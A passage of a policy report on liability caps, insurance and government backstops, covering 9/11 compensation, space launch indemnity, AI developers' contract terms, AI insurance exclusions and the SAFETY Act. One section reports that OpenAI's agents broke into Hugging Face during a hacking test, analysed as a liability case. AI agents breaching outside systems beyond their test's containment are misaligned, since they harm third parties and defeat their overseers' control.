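The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them on the ground, and caused tens of billions of dollars of property damage. American Airlines and United Airlines faced claims that they had failed to keep the attackers off their planes. The airlines had about $1.5 billion of liability insurance per plane, or $6 billion for all four. The attacks had also grounded flights and frightened away passengers, and lenders might have refused to finance an airline facing unlimited liability.

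Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) ten days after the September 11 attacks. The act gave airlines $5 billion for their losses and up to $10 billion in federal credit, according to *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act*, a summary by the law firm Kreindler. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. Two months later, Congress extended similar limits to other potential defendants, including the planes' manufacturer and the owners of the World Trade Center.

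The same act created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which paid the injured and the families of the dead without requiring proof of fault. Claimants had to give up the right to sue anyone over the attacks except the terrorists and those who had knowingly helped them. The money came from the Treasury, and Congress set no limit on the total. The fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, calculated each award from the victim's lost earnings and a standard sum for suffering, then deducted life insurance, pensions and similar payments.

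By the time it closed, the fund had paid about $7 billion. Roughly $6 billion went to the families of 2,880 people who died, an average of $2.1 million per death, and the rest went to 2,680 injured people. About 97% of eligible families chose the fund over a lawsuit.

The families of just under 100 victims sued instead. Nearly all settled, for a reported total of about $500 million, or more than $5 million per victim. The fund's average is lower partly because of its deductions, and families of high earners had the most to gain from suing. Those who sued also waited years for their money, so the higher average does not show that the other families made a mistake. The owners and insurers of damaged property brought much larger claims, most of which settled in 2010 for $1.2 billion.

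The main reported settlements add up to roughly $2 billion, so the airlines' insurance never ran out. The limit probably still reduced what claimants received. The two planes that hit the World Trade Center had $3 billion of cover between them, and the property damage was many times greater. Claimants could not threaten to take the rest from the airlines' own assets. The fund mattered even more, because it diverted thousands of death and injury claims from the airlines and their insurers.

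This was much more generous to the families than a cap alone or a cap with a fixed fund. But they received the money only because Congress chose to provide it after the attacks, and Congress had done nothing similar for the families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The airlines' limit was also retroactive, so it cannot have made them less careful before the attacks, but it may have led other companies to expect similar help after a future disaster.

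The government's costs also kept growing. Many rescue workers and local residents became ill from the dust only after the fund had closed. Congress reopened it in 2011 and extended it in 2019 to accept claims until 2090. The reopened fund has awarded well over $12 billion, more than the original fund did.

### How the government replaced war-risk insurance

Airline liability policies normally exclude war and terrorism, so airlines buy that cover separately. Within a week of the September 11 attacks, insurers gave seven days' notice that they were cancelling this cover, as the contracts allowed. They then offered only $50 million of cover for harm to people and property on the ground, at a much higher price. Airlines could not operate normally with so little, because the companies that leased or financed their planes required far more cover.

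Before the cancellation took effect, the US government sold airlines cover for claims above $50 million. It used its power under *49 USC Chapter 443* to insure aircraft when airlines cannot buy cover on reasonable terms. The government could also reimburse airlines for the increase in their premiums.

Congress added a cap for future attacks. The Secretary of Transportation could certify that an airline was the victim of a terrorist act, which limited its liability to third parties to $100 million. The government had to pay the rest and nobody could win punitive damages, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44303*, a summary of the statute. The limit for September 11 itself did not come with public money for everything above it. If a future attack had caused $2 billion of harm to third parties, the airline would have owed $100 million and taxpayers $1.9 billion.

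The U.S. Code applies this protection only to attacks between 22 September 2001 and 11 December 2014. The government's main insurance program also lapsed on 11 December 2014, and airlines went back to commercial insurers, who by then were offering adequate cover again. Under a separate section of the Code, the government may still insure an airline for up to 90 days if an insurer has unilaterally terminated the airline's war-risk liability cover.

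The temporary backstop therefore ended, although it took 13 years. It filled a gap in cover that opened suddenly, when insurers could not estimate the chance of another attack. Private cover returned as years passed without another attack, but it might not return for a risk that keeps changing.

### What happens before a rocket launch

The United States has had a special liability scheme for commercial launches since 1988, partly because of a 1972 treaty. Under the treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes to other countries, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains. If a private American rocket fell on a Mexican town, Mexico could claim compensation from the US government, so the government wanted launch companies to carry insurance that protected it. The treaty does not cover a launching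 country's own citizens, so a Texas family harmed by the rocket would have to rely on the launch company, its insurer and Congress.

Competition was the other reason. In 2012 China, France and Russia all offered launch companies unlimited government indemnities, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012).

Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it considers reasonably likely. The rules are in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*. For harm to third parties, such as people who live near the flight path, the FAA counts any loss with at least a one in ten million chance of occurring. For government property, the threshold is one in 100,000.

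The launch company must then buy insurance for those amounts, up to a maximum of $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property. These limits drop if the world market does not offer that much cover at a reasonable cost. Most requirements are much lower. The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an industry committee that advised the agency, states that the maximum probable loss is often about $100 million.

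*51 U.S.C. § 50914 Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* requires a single liability policy to protect the launch company, its customers, all the contractors and the government, at no cost to the government. The policy must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside cash for a deductible. The insurer cannot refuse a victim's claim because the launch company went bankrupt or failed to pay its premium.

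The participants must also sign cross-waivers, giving up claims against one another. Suppose a faulty valve destroys a rocket and the $200 million satellite it carries. The satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company or the valve's maker, so it buys its own insurance or bears the loss. Each company also takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. These waivers resemble the reciprocal indemnities between railroads, except that federal law requires them. The regulations also settle whether gross negligence is covered, a question that divided the railroads and the courts. They make an exception only for willful misconduct, so a grossly negligent valve maker keeps its protection.

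With cross-waivers, participants do not have to insure against one another's lawsuits. The waivers also remove a supplier's liability to the other participants for a defective part, though a supplier whose parts cause launch failures will soon lose its customers.

People who pay to fly on a rocket have much less legal protection than airline passengers. They must waive all claims against the US government and its contractors, regardless of fault. The regulations also require them to waive claims against the launch company, although under the published text this requirement expires in September 2025 unless Congress extends it.

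### Who pays after a launch accident

The insurer pays first, up to the amount the FAA required. Above that, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* put that limit at $3.1 billion in 2017 dollars, and prices have since risen by about a third, so it is now roughly $4 billion. The government does not pay for damage caused by the launch company's willful misconduct.

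Nothing above the government's layer limits what the launch company owes. Alicia Cackley, a GAO director, told Congress that liability at this level returns to the company, which may buy extra insurance but does not have to. The table assumes required insurance of $100 million and a government limit of $4 billion:

| Damage | Insurer pays | Government pays if Congress agrees | Company owes if Congress agrees | Company owes if Congress refuses |
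|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | 0 | $900 million |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $4 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion |

The outcome in the last column is a real possibility because the government owes nothing until Congress provides the money. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), an article by a space lawyer, puts “indemnification” in quotation marks for this reason.

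Section 50915 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, sets out the procedure. The Secretary of Transportation surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Once a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan recommending where to find the money. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days of continuous session, but neither chamber has to approve it. A plan for a single accident cannot exceed $1.5 billion, and the statute adjusts the overall limit for inflation but not this figure. Congress might therefore need to pass a separate law to pay the full $4 billion.

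A launch company is much less protected than a reactor owner, whose cap holds whatever Congress does. If Congress does nothing after a launch disaster, the victims can pursue the launch company for everything the insurance did not cover. A rich company therefore still has a good reason to be careful about very large accidents, but a start-up with little money would go bankrupt, and its victims would depend on Congress.

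The government's layer also fills two gaps in the insurance. For an orbital launch, the required cover can end 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. If a spent stage falls on a house a year later, the government can pay from the first dollar, but only if Congress provides the money. It can do the same when a standard policy exclusion applies. This could matter for rockets that carry nuclear power systems. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) describes radioactive contamination as one of the insurance problems for these launches.

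### Disputes over the maximum probable loss

The FAA's calculation sets the amount of loss above which the government pays instead of the insurer. Since 2016, the agency has used software to simulate a wide range of accidents and estimate how many people each would kill or seriously injure. If it finds a one in ten million chance of 30 or more casualties, it multiplies 30 by $3 million to get $90 million, then adds an amount for property damage.

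The FAA has used $3 million per casualty since the 1980s. GAO concluded in 2017 that this was probably too low, which leaves the government with more of the risk than Congress intended. Adjusted for inflation since 1988, the figure would now be more than $8 million, and a $100 million requirement based entirely on casualties would be about $280 million.

The same GAO report found that the FAA's old method had overestimated the number of casualties. The FAA corrected that error, which tended to reduce insurance requirements, but did not correct its cost-per-casualty figure, which would have raised them. GAO's next review, *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), found that the FAA had also not considered how its new method would affect companies' premiums or the government's potential costs.

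The industry committee wanted to keep the $3 million figure. It wrote that insurance requirements of $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable and "most likely unachievable" across the industry. This may be true for small launch companies, but SpaceX, which conducts about five in six American launches, could surely afford more insurance than a start-up. The committee's report mentions an average of $5.2 million for deaths in general aviation accidents, which suggests $3 million is too low.

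The committee also thought the risk threshold was too strict, and proposed raising it from one in ten million to one in a million. Insurers would then cover fewer of the rarest accidents, and the government would cover more. The committee fairly criticized how the FAA had chosen the existing threshold. In 1996 the FAA explained that at one in a million, it would expect no third-party losses, so companies would need no insurance. It did not think Congress had intended that. It chose one in ten million because that threshold would require companies to buy insurance, not because of any evidence about what they should cover.

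The committee's other arguments are weaker. It pointed out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 had not injured any uninvolved member of the public. But that record would be unsurprising even if one launch in 5,000 injured somebody, so it provides almost no evidence about one-in-a-million accidents. The committee also wanted to match the FAA's safety rule, which limits each person's risk to one in a million. That is a different quantity, as the committee acknowledged. If 100,000 people each face that risk, the expected number of casualties is 0.1, far too high for an insurer to ignore.

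If the FAA's calculations are correct, the threshold hardly matters to taxpayers. Suppose a company insures its full maximum probable loss, and the government pays $4 billion whenever damage exceeds it. The expected cost to the government is then at most

$4 billion × 1/10,000,000 = $400 per launch

With the committee's threshold, it would be $4,000. A company that spends millions of dollars on a launch could easily pay either sum as a fee. The backstop is worth much more than this only if the FAA's model misses something, such as a kind of failure that nobody has simulated, and in that case the required insurance would also be too small.

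Outsiders have had difficulty checking the model. The FAA refused the committee's request for full access to reports from the contractor that built its risk software. Greater openness could also improve safety, because companies could run the calculation themselves and see how a different launch site or flight path would reduce their insurance bill.

In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that it had chosen one preferred modelling tool for all launches. GAO still lists its recommendations on the risk threshold, the cost to companies and the government, and consultation with insurers as open, more than eight years after it made them.

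### A temporary scheme that Congress keeps renewing

The government appears never to have paid a claim under its layer of coverage. GAO (2012) reported that no accident had produced claims above the required insurance, and the FAA committee wrote in 2024 that third-party claims had been a small fraction of the insured amounts, even when rockets failed. So nobody knows how quickly Congress would approve a compensation plan, or whether it would approve one for a company that voters blamed for a disaster.

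Congress designed the arrangement to expire, but has extended the deadline nine times since 1999. The latest extension, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, runs through September 2028, according to SpaceNews. A company that submits a complete licence application before the deadline keeps the protection for launches under that licence.

The case for the scheme was stronger in 1988, when American companies had few commercial launches and foreign rivals had government support. In 2024 American companies conducted nearly 60% of the world's launches, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO concluded in 2012 that private insurers could provide some of the cover the government was offering, Occupational Health & Safety reported. Congress could have raised the $500 million ceiling on required insurance as the insurance market grew, much as nuclear insurance and retrospective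 premiums gradually replaced the original reactor indemnity. But the launch scheme has no mechanism for automatically shifting risk back to the industry, and Congress has had little reason to add one because the government has never had to pay.

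## How contracts and insurance allocate AI losses today

AI developers have neither a statutory cap on their liability nor a government indemnity. They use contracts to limit what they owe business customers, and both developers and customers try to pass some of their losses to insurers. These arrangements do little for the victims of a catastrophe, because most victims would have no contract with the developer, and the developer's insurance would cover only a small part of the damage.

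### Twelve months of fees

The largest developers use almost the same contractual cap. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's services agreement uses the same period, as does the Microsoft Customer Agreement for subscriptions, according to Law Insider, a library of contract clauses. Google's cloud terms also use it, but cap liability for free services at $5,000. A business that spent $200,000 on a model last year can therefore recover at most $200,000, even if the model's mistake cost it $30 million.

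The liability cap depends on how much the customer spends, which may have little to do with how much harm the model could cause. An engineering firm might spend only $5,000 on a model that checks its bridge designs.

The contracts exclude indirect losses, so customers cannot recover many of their losses even below the cap. Anthropic's terms list lost profits, lost production and lost data as indirect losses. If a model's scheduling error stops a factory for a week, the owner may recover nothing for the missed output.

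OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms make no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs those terms for American customers, and it does not let a company escape liability for deliberate harm.

CSIS reports that even large companies accept these terms, which they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few developers sell frontier models. It also argues, reasonably, that developers cannot estimate their own risk well and so can hardly be expected to take on their customers' risk too. But a small business that uses a developer's model knows even less about it and is less able to absorb a large loss.

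### What the copyright indemnities cover

Copyright is the main exception to the 12-month cap. Anthropic promises to defend a business customer and pay any judgment if an author sues the customer over text that Anthropic's model produced. The promise also covers claims over the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google make similar promises to business customers.

These indemnities have many exclusions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection for a model's output if the customer

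- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe someone's rights;
- ignored or switched off OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features;
- modified the output or combined it with other companies' products;
- had no right to use the material it gave the model;
- used the output in a way that violates a trademark; or
- received the infringing material from a third party's offering.

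The exclusion for modified or combined output could matter a lot because businesses often edit what a model writes or build it into their own products. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Anthropic also excludes claims that a customer infringed a patent by using an invention the model described.

OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services. Google's indemnity covers only the services on a published list and, for models used through its Vertex AI interface, only "generally available versions". Businesses that try the newest models early may therefore have the least protection.

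Developers' indemnities cover copyright claims but not death, injury, discrimination, fraud or cyberattacks. Developers have good reasons to cover copyright, because they chose the training data, which customers cannot inspect, and one legal defense may serve thousands of customers. Customers cannot inspect a model for dangerous flaws either, but they probably have more influence over the excluded harms than over copyright infringement, because they decide what to use the model for and how closely to supervise it.

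### One injury and three companies

Suppose a small company builds a home-repair app on a developer's model, under terms like OpenAI's. The app gives a customer wrong instructions for fixing a gas boiler. The boiler explodes, and the customer is entitled to $5 million in damages. The app company has $1 million in assets and a $2 million liability policy, and it paid the developer $200,000 over the past year.

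The table shows who ends up paying. It assumes that the customer wins, and that the developer pays the full $200,000 if the app company claims against it under the contract.

| Whom the customer sues | Insurer pays | App company pays | Developer pays | Customer left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App company, with a policy that covers AI | $2 million | $1 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| App company, with a policy that excludes AI | 0 | $1 million | $200,000 | $3.8 million |
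| Developer, with no indemnity from the app company | 0 | 0 | $5 million | 0 |
| Developer, with an indemnity from the app company, whose policy excludes AI | 0 | $1 million | $4 million | 0 |

The app company would probably recover less than the $200,000, and might recover nothing, because OpenAI's agreement makes its business customers solely responsible for checking the model's output and deciding how to use it.

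The injured customer never accepted the developer's terms, so the cap does not apply and the customer can sue the developer for the full $5 million. Someone who used the developer's own chatbot would have accepted its consumer terms and so would be in a different position. Proving the claim is harder, because the developer would argue that it owed the customer no duty, or that the app company should have tested its product.

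In the last row, the developer pays the customer and then demands the money back from the app company. OpenAI's business customers promise to cover third parties' claims related to the applications they build, and the 12-month cap does not apply to this indemnity. For the same accident, the app company could owe OpenAI $5 million, while OpenAI would owe the app company at most $200,000. The app company has only $1 million, so the developer bears the rest. A court might also read the indemnity narrowly if the developer's own negligence had caused the explosion.

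Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity. It covers claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, but not every claim related to an application. If the app company had followed the rules, Anthropic would be more likely to bear the $5 million itself.

These terms matter more as businesses give models more freedom to act. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and for supervising them closely enough for the task. This is reasonable if a user tells an agent to spend too much money, but less reasonable if the agent does something that neither the user nor OpenAI expected, because OpenAI is better placed to find and fix the fault.

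### A victim without a contract

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Suppose Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and the breach cost it $20 million in investigation, repairs and lost business. OpenAI could not apply its 12-month cap to the claim, or seek indemnity from a business customer, because no customer had deployed the agents. Even if Hugging Face did buy services from OpenAI, the cap limits only liability "under the agreement", and an attack during OpenAI's own testing has little to do with that purchase.

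The claim would also avoid some of the usual difficulties of suing an AI developer, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and could not blame a criminal user or a careless customer. But the claim could still fail. Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI had taken too little care to contain the agents, and courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

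Hugging Face's own insurer might pay first, since CSIS notes that standalone cyber policies can still cover security breaches that involve AI. If such a policy paid $15 million of the $20 million, the insurer could take over that part of the claim and sue OpenAI for it, while Hugging Face pursued the other $5 million. Even if OpenAI's own insurers paid nothing, a company valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay both claims. If the agents had broken into 10,000 companies and done as much damage to each, the total would be $200 billion, which OpenAI could not easily pay.

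### How much cover developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used Aon to buy up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of intangible assets, said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (the capital that insurers are willing to commit to a risk) for developers of frontier models.

OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is less than the $500 million that a single American nuclear site must carry, and it would pay 3% of a $10 billion loss. It is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thought a single company might be able to buy. Trout was estimating what the market could provide, so the gap shows how much the market would have to change.

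Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times the size of OpenAI's insurance cover, to settle a copyright case over the books it used for training. It is paying from its own funds and, according to CSIS, has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Anthropic can afford this more easily since its share sale, but investors provided that money to build the business, and the company's computing commitments are far larger than the sum it raised.

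Both companies have also reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A developer that puts $1 billion into a captive has no more money than before, but the $1 billion is set aside for claims and may be harder to spend on computing or lose to other creditors in a bankruptcy. The captive can also buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money. Without reinsurance, a captive only partitions the company's balance sheet, as CSIS points out.

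Businesses that use AI can buy specialist policies, but with low limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and now insures its performance. These policies could easily cover the $5 million boiler explosion. They would contribute little to a $10 billion loss unless it were spread across hundreds of insured businesses, the situation insurers most want to avoid.

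### The AI exclusions

Most companies' ordinary liability policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses that they never considered when they set the premium. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price these risks.

Insurers are now seeking the option to exclude AI losses from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites.

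Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such a clause, the app company could lose its cover because the customer's lawsuit also blamed the app's advice, even if a badly made valve had caused the explosion. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy's limit.

Insurers do not always use the exclusions they have permission to use. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply the one it filed. It is therefore hard to tell how many businesses have already lost cover. A business may learn that it has lost cover only after an accident.

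One widely reproduced table makes the gaps in insurance for AI risks look larger than they are. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted it from an analysis by Aon that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are marked as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. But many of the 90 are risks that nobody would expect that type of policy to cover. A business buys a cyber policy for data breaches and a specialist policy for patent claims, so it does not need its general liability policy to cover either. The gaps that matter are the risks that no policy covers, and CSIS says some exist.

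Exclusions also affect people who have never seen the policy. In the boiler example, the exclusion costs the injured customer $2 million if the developer is not liable, because the app company has no other way to pay. The app company loses its $1 million either way.

### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. An insurer that covers all of them expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of that total, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is only about $10 million, so $130 million would cover the claims in almost every year.

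Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that the losses occur only if it fails. The insurer's expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Insuring more businesses that use the model would only increase the loss in the year it fails.

Most AI losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. A fault that makes a model reject qualified job applicants will not hurt a business that uses the same model to summarise contracts. Let *N* be the number of businesses, *p* the chance that each has a loss, *L* the size of the loss and *ρ* the correlation between any two businesses' losses. The standard deviation of the insurer's total is

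*L* × √(*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

This gives the $10 million above if *ρ* is zero, but $100 million, as much as the expected loss, if *ρ* is only 0.01. Even a very weak correlation between customers therefore removes most of the benefit of pooling, because there are so many pairs of customers.

Insurers already cover correlated losses from natural disasters such as hurricanes, thunderstorms, floods and wildfires, which together cost them more than $100 billion in a typical recent year. Reinsurers can balance one region against another because a hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. But a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses in both places on the same day.

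An insurer could still cover the $10 billion loss if investors put up the money, but they would want to be paid every year for taking the risk. If they required 10% of the amount at stake, customers would have to pay $1 billion a year on top of the $100 million in expected losses. Most customers would refuse to pay 11 times their expected loss. Correlation therefore makes full cover extremely expensive, though not necessarily impossible, and insurers can protect themselves more cheaply with low limits and exclusions.

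### Whether AI is insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can estimate the losses: whether they are random, how large the worst one could be, how large and how frequent they are on average, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. The other four concern premiums, policy limits, public policy and the law.

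The Geneva Association applied this test to generative AI in October 2025. According to CSIS's detailed account, AI failed three criteria, faced significant challenges on five and passed one. CSIS's opening summary of findings and detailed account both list the maximum loss and the customer's superior knowledge among the failures. They differ on the third. The summary lists loss frequency, while the detailed account, which gives a reason, lists average loss amount.

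An insurer would price copyright claims, frauds and chatbot mistakes separately, and the amounts within each category would vary much less than AI losses overall. This weakens CSIS's argument that nobody can estimate an average AI loss when the examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS attributes all of these examples to the same failure, a system that confidently generates false content. But Anthropic's case concerned how it had obtained the books it trained on, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud that used deepfaked executives.

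A more serious problem is that the customer knows more than the insurer, who often cannot tell which models a business uses, what it uses them for, or whether an employee checks the results. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion rather than data. More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey wanted cover designed for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, so a lack of demand is not the obstacle.

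The American tort and insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insurability are exaggerated. Their view has some support in the market for everyday losses, where specialist insurers already sell cover that a simple reading of Berliner's criteria would rule out. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way, as insurers began to exclude cyber risks in the late 1990s and then built a separate market for them in the 2010s. But that market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned from a steady supply of small and medium-sized claims. They can learn about chatbot errors in the same way, but not about an AI-assisted pandemic.

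### Insurers as regulators

CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. Insurers have often improved safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the association that still writes many American fire codes, and car insurers fund the institute that crash-tests new cars. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects insurers of catastrophic AI risk to inspect developers, much as nuclear insurers inspect power plants, and to support safety research.

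In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurance will do much to make AI safer, citing the record of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers did not know how often they occurred or what they cost. When insurers did collect data, attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

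Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication but not whether it was set up properly. Brokers and customers disliked more intrusive checks, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to a competitor. Insurers therefore based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them.

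Insurers learned little about which precautions worked, even from claims. After a cyberattack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes kept the details out of the record because the victim's opponents might use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability more than their risk, and expect the same with AI.

CSIS claims that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but it also says the market never developed a way to verify what customers were doing. Both could be true if companies adopted the controls that insurers asked for without implementing them well, which would make cyber insurance a poor precedent for AI safety.

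The disagreement partly reflects different kinds of customer. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a market with many small policies, where a thorough inspection could cost more than the premium. There are only a few frontier developers, and a single policy could be large enough to pay for a team of inspectors. A nuclear insurer also has the advantage that its customers cannot switch to a more lenient rival. Early AI policies for businesses include both approaches. The insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, similar to the cyber questionnaires, while Munich Re's evaluation of the mortgage tool is closer to an inspection.

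An insurer also needs enough money at stake to justify funding safety research. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and $20 million of safety research would halve that chance. An insurer that covers the whole loss would save $50 million a year in expected claims, so it would gain by paying for the research. With a limit of $300 million, it would save only $1.5 million a year. With the cover reported for OpenAI, an insurer might pay for a few visits by experts, but it would have little reason to fund the research that Trout hopes for.

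Even with more cover in place, insurers would not know which precautions to demand. Nuclear engineers understood much of what could go wrong in a reactor, but Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement about how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They would rather have the government require companies to report incidents and safeguards, and they praise California's SB 53 for taking this approach. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents. Either would let insurers begin to compare the losses of businesses that took different precautions. For catastrophes, insurers would still have to rely on near misses, tests, and what developers were willing to show them.

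## Laws that grant liability protection in exchange for safety conditions

Just as an insurer can reward a careful company with a lower premium, a legislature can reward it with protection from lawsuits. Three American laws do this for sellers of antiterrorism technology, oil companies and vaccine manufacturers, and several recent bills would do it for AI developers.

Such an exchange has five parts: the condition a company must meet, the party that checks compliance, the protection the company receives, the conduct that forfeits it, and the source of compensation for victims. Canada's law on crude oil trains has all five, but its only condition is that the railway carry enough insurance to pay for an accident. Under the three American laws, protection also depends on how safe the company or its product is.

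### How the SAFETY Act protects approved sellers

After September 11, companies that made bomb detectors and similar products worried that victims of the next attack would sue them for failing to stop it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approves technologies for protection at two levels, designation and certification. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists recent approvals for vehicle barriers, baggage scanners and an airport's entire security plan.

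DHS weighs seven factors when deciding whether to designate a technology, including how well it works and whether the seller would offer it without liability protection. An applicant does not have to satisfy all seven, according to DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006). DHS also decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps what the seller owes for one attack. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* bars DHS from requiring more insurance than private insurers offer at prices that would not "unreasonably distort" the price of the technology.

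Suppose DHS requires the seller of a designated scanner to carry $100 million of insurance, and the scanner misses a bomb that causes $1 billion of harm at a stadium. The victims can collect at most $100 million from the seller, and the act provides no public money for the other $900 million. The act also bars punitive damages and deducts other benefits from what victims can claim. A family with a $1 million loss and $400,000 of life insurance could claim no more than $600,000.

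Certification can eliminate even the $100 million. To obtain it, the seller must submit safety and hazard analyses, and DHS must review whether the design is safe and will perform as intended. Courts must then presume that the seller can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build to the government's specifications. DHS interprets this defense as blocking claims over defective design or failure to warn. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving DHS information.

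The protection therefore depends heavily on the quality of DHS's review. According to DHS's *FAQs*, the department evaluates the evidence the seller submits and usually decides within 120 days of a complete application. It expects a detector's maker to provide data such as detection and false alarm rates in realistic conditions, but a lack of scientific studies does not by itself rule out approval.

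DHS's list includes a walk-through scanner made by Evolv. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons, and the company settled. The list shows that DHS approved the scanner in September 2026 and that the approval lasts until March 2032. DHS may have seen good evidence that the scanner works, but it keeps applications confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

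DHS deliberately made the protection hard to lose. Its earlier rules would have ended protection automatically if a seller made a significant, unapproved change that could reduce a product's safety or effectiveness. Companies and the American Bar Association objected that after an attack, victims' lawyers would search for any such change. DHS dropped the provision in 2006 and said it generally did not intend to attach conditions to its approvals. Sellers must still report significant changes, and a seller that ignores DHS's instructions about a change may be unable to rely on the act in court. An approval lasts five to eight years, but its expiry affects only future sales. A scanner sold while the approval is in force stays protected, even if attackers later learn how to defeat it.

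### MGM and the declaration of terrorism

The SAFETY Act applies only to an "act of terrorism", which the U.S. Code defines as an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines is unlawful, causes harm in the United States (with exceptions for American planes and ships), and involves weapons or other methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or loss. The definition does not mention a political motive. A seller can win approval years before an attack and not know whether its protection applies until the Secretary decides afterward.

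MGM Resorts tried to use the SAFETY Act without such a decision. On 1 October 2017, a gunman in MGM's Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on an outdoor concert, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM also owned the concert grounds and had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, a company with SAFETY Act approval, to provide security there. In July 2018, MGM sued victims of the shooting and asked federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing.

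MGM wanted the courts to decide for themselves whether the Las Vegas shooting was terrorism (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). DHS responded on its website that the Secretary had the authority to make that decision and had not yet done so.

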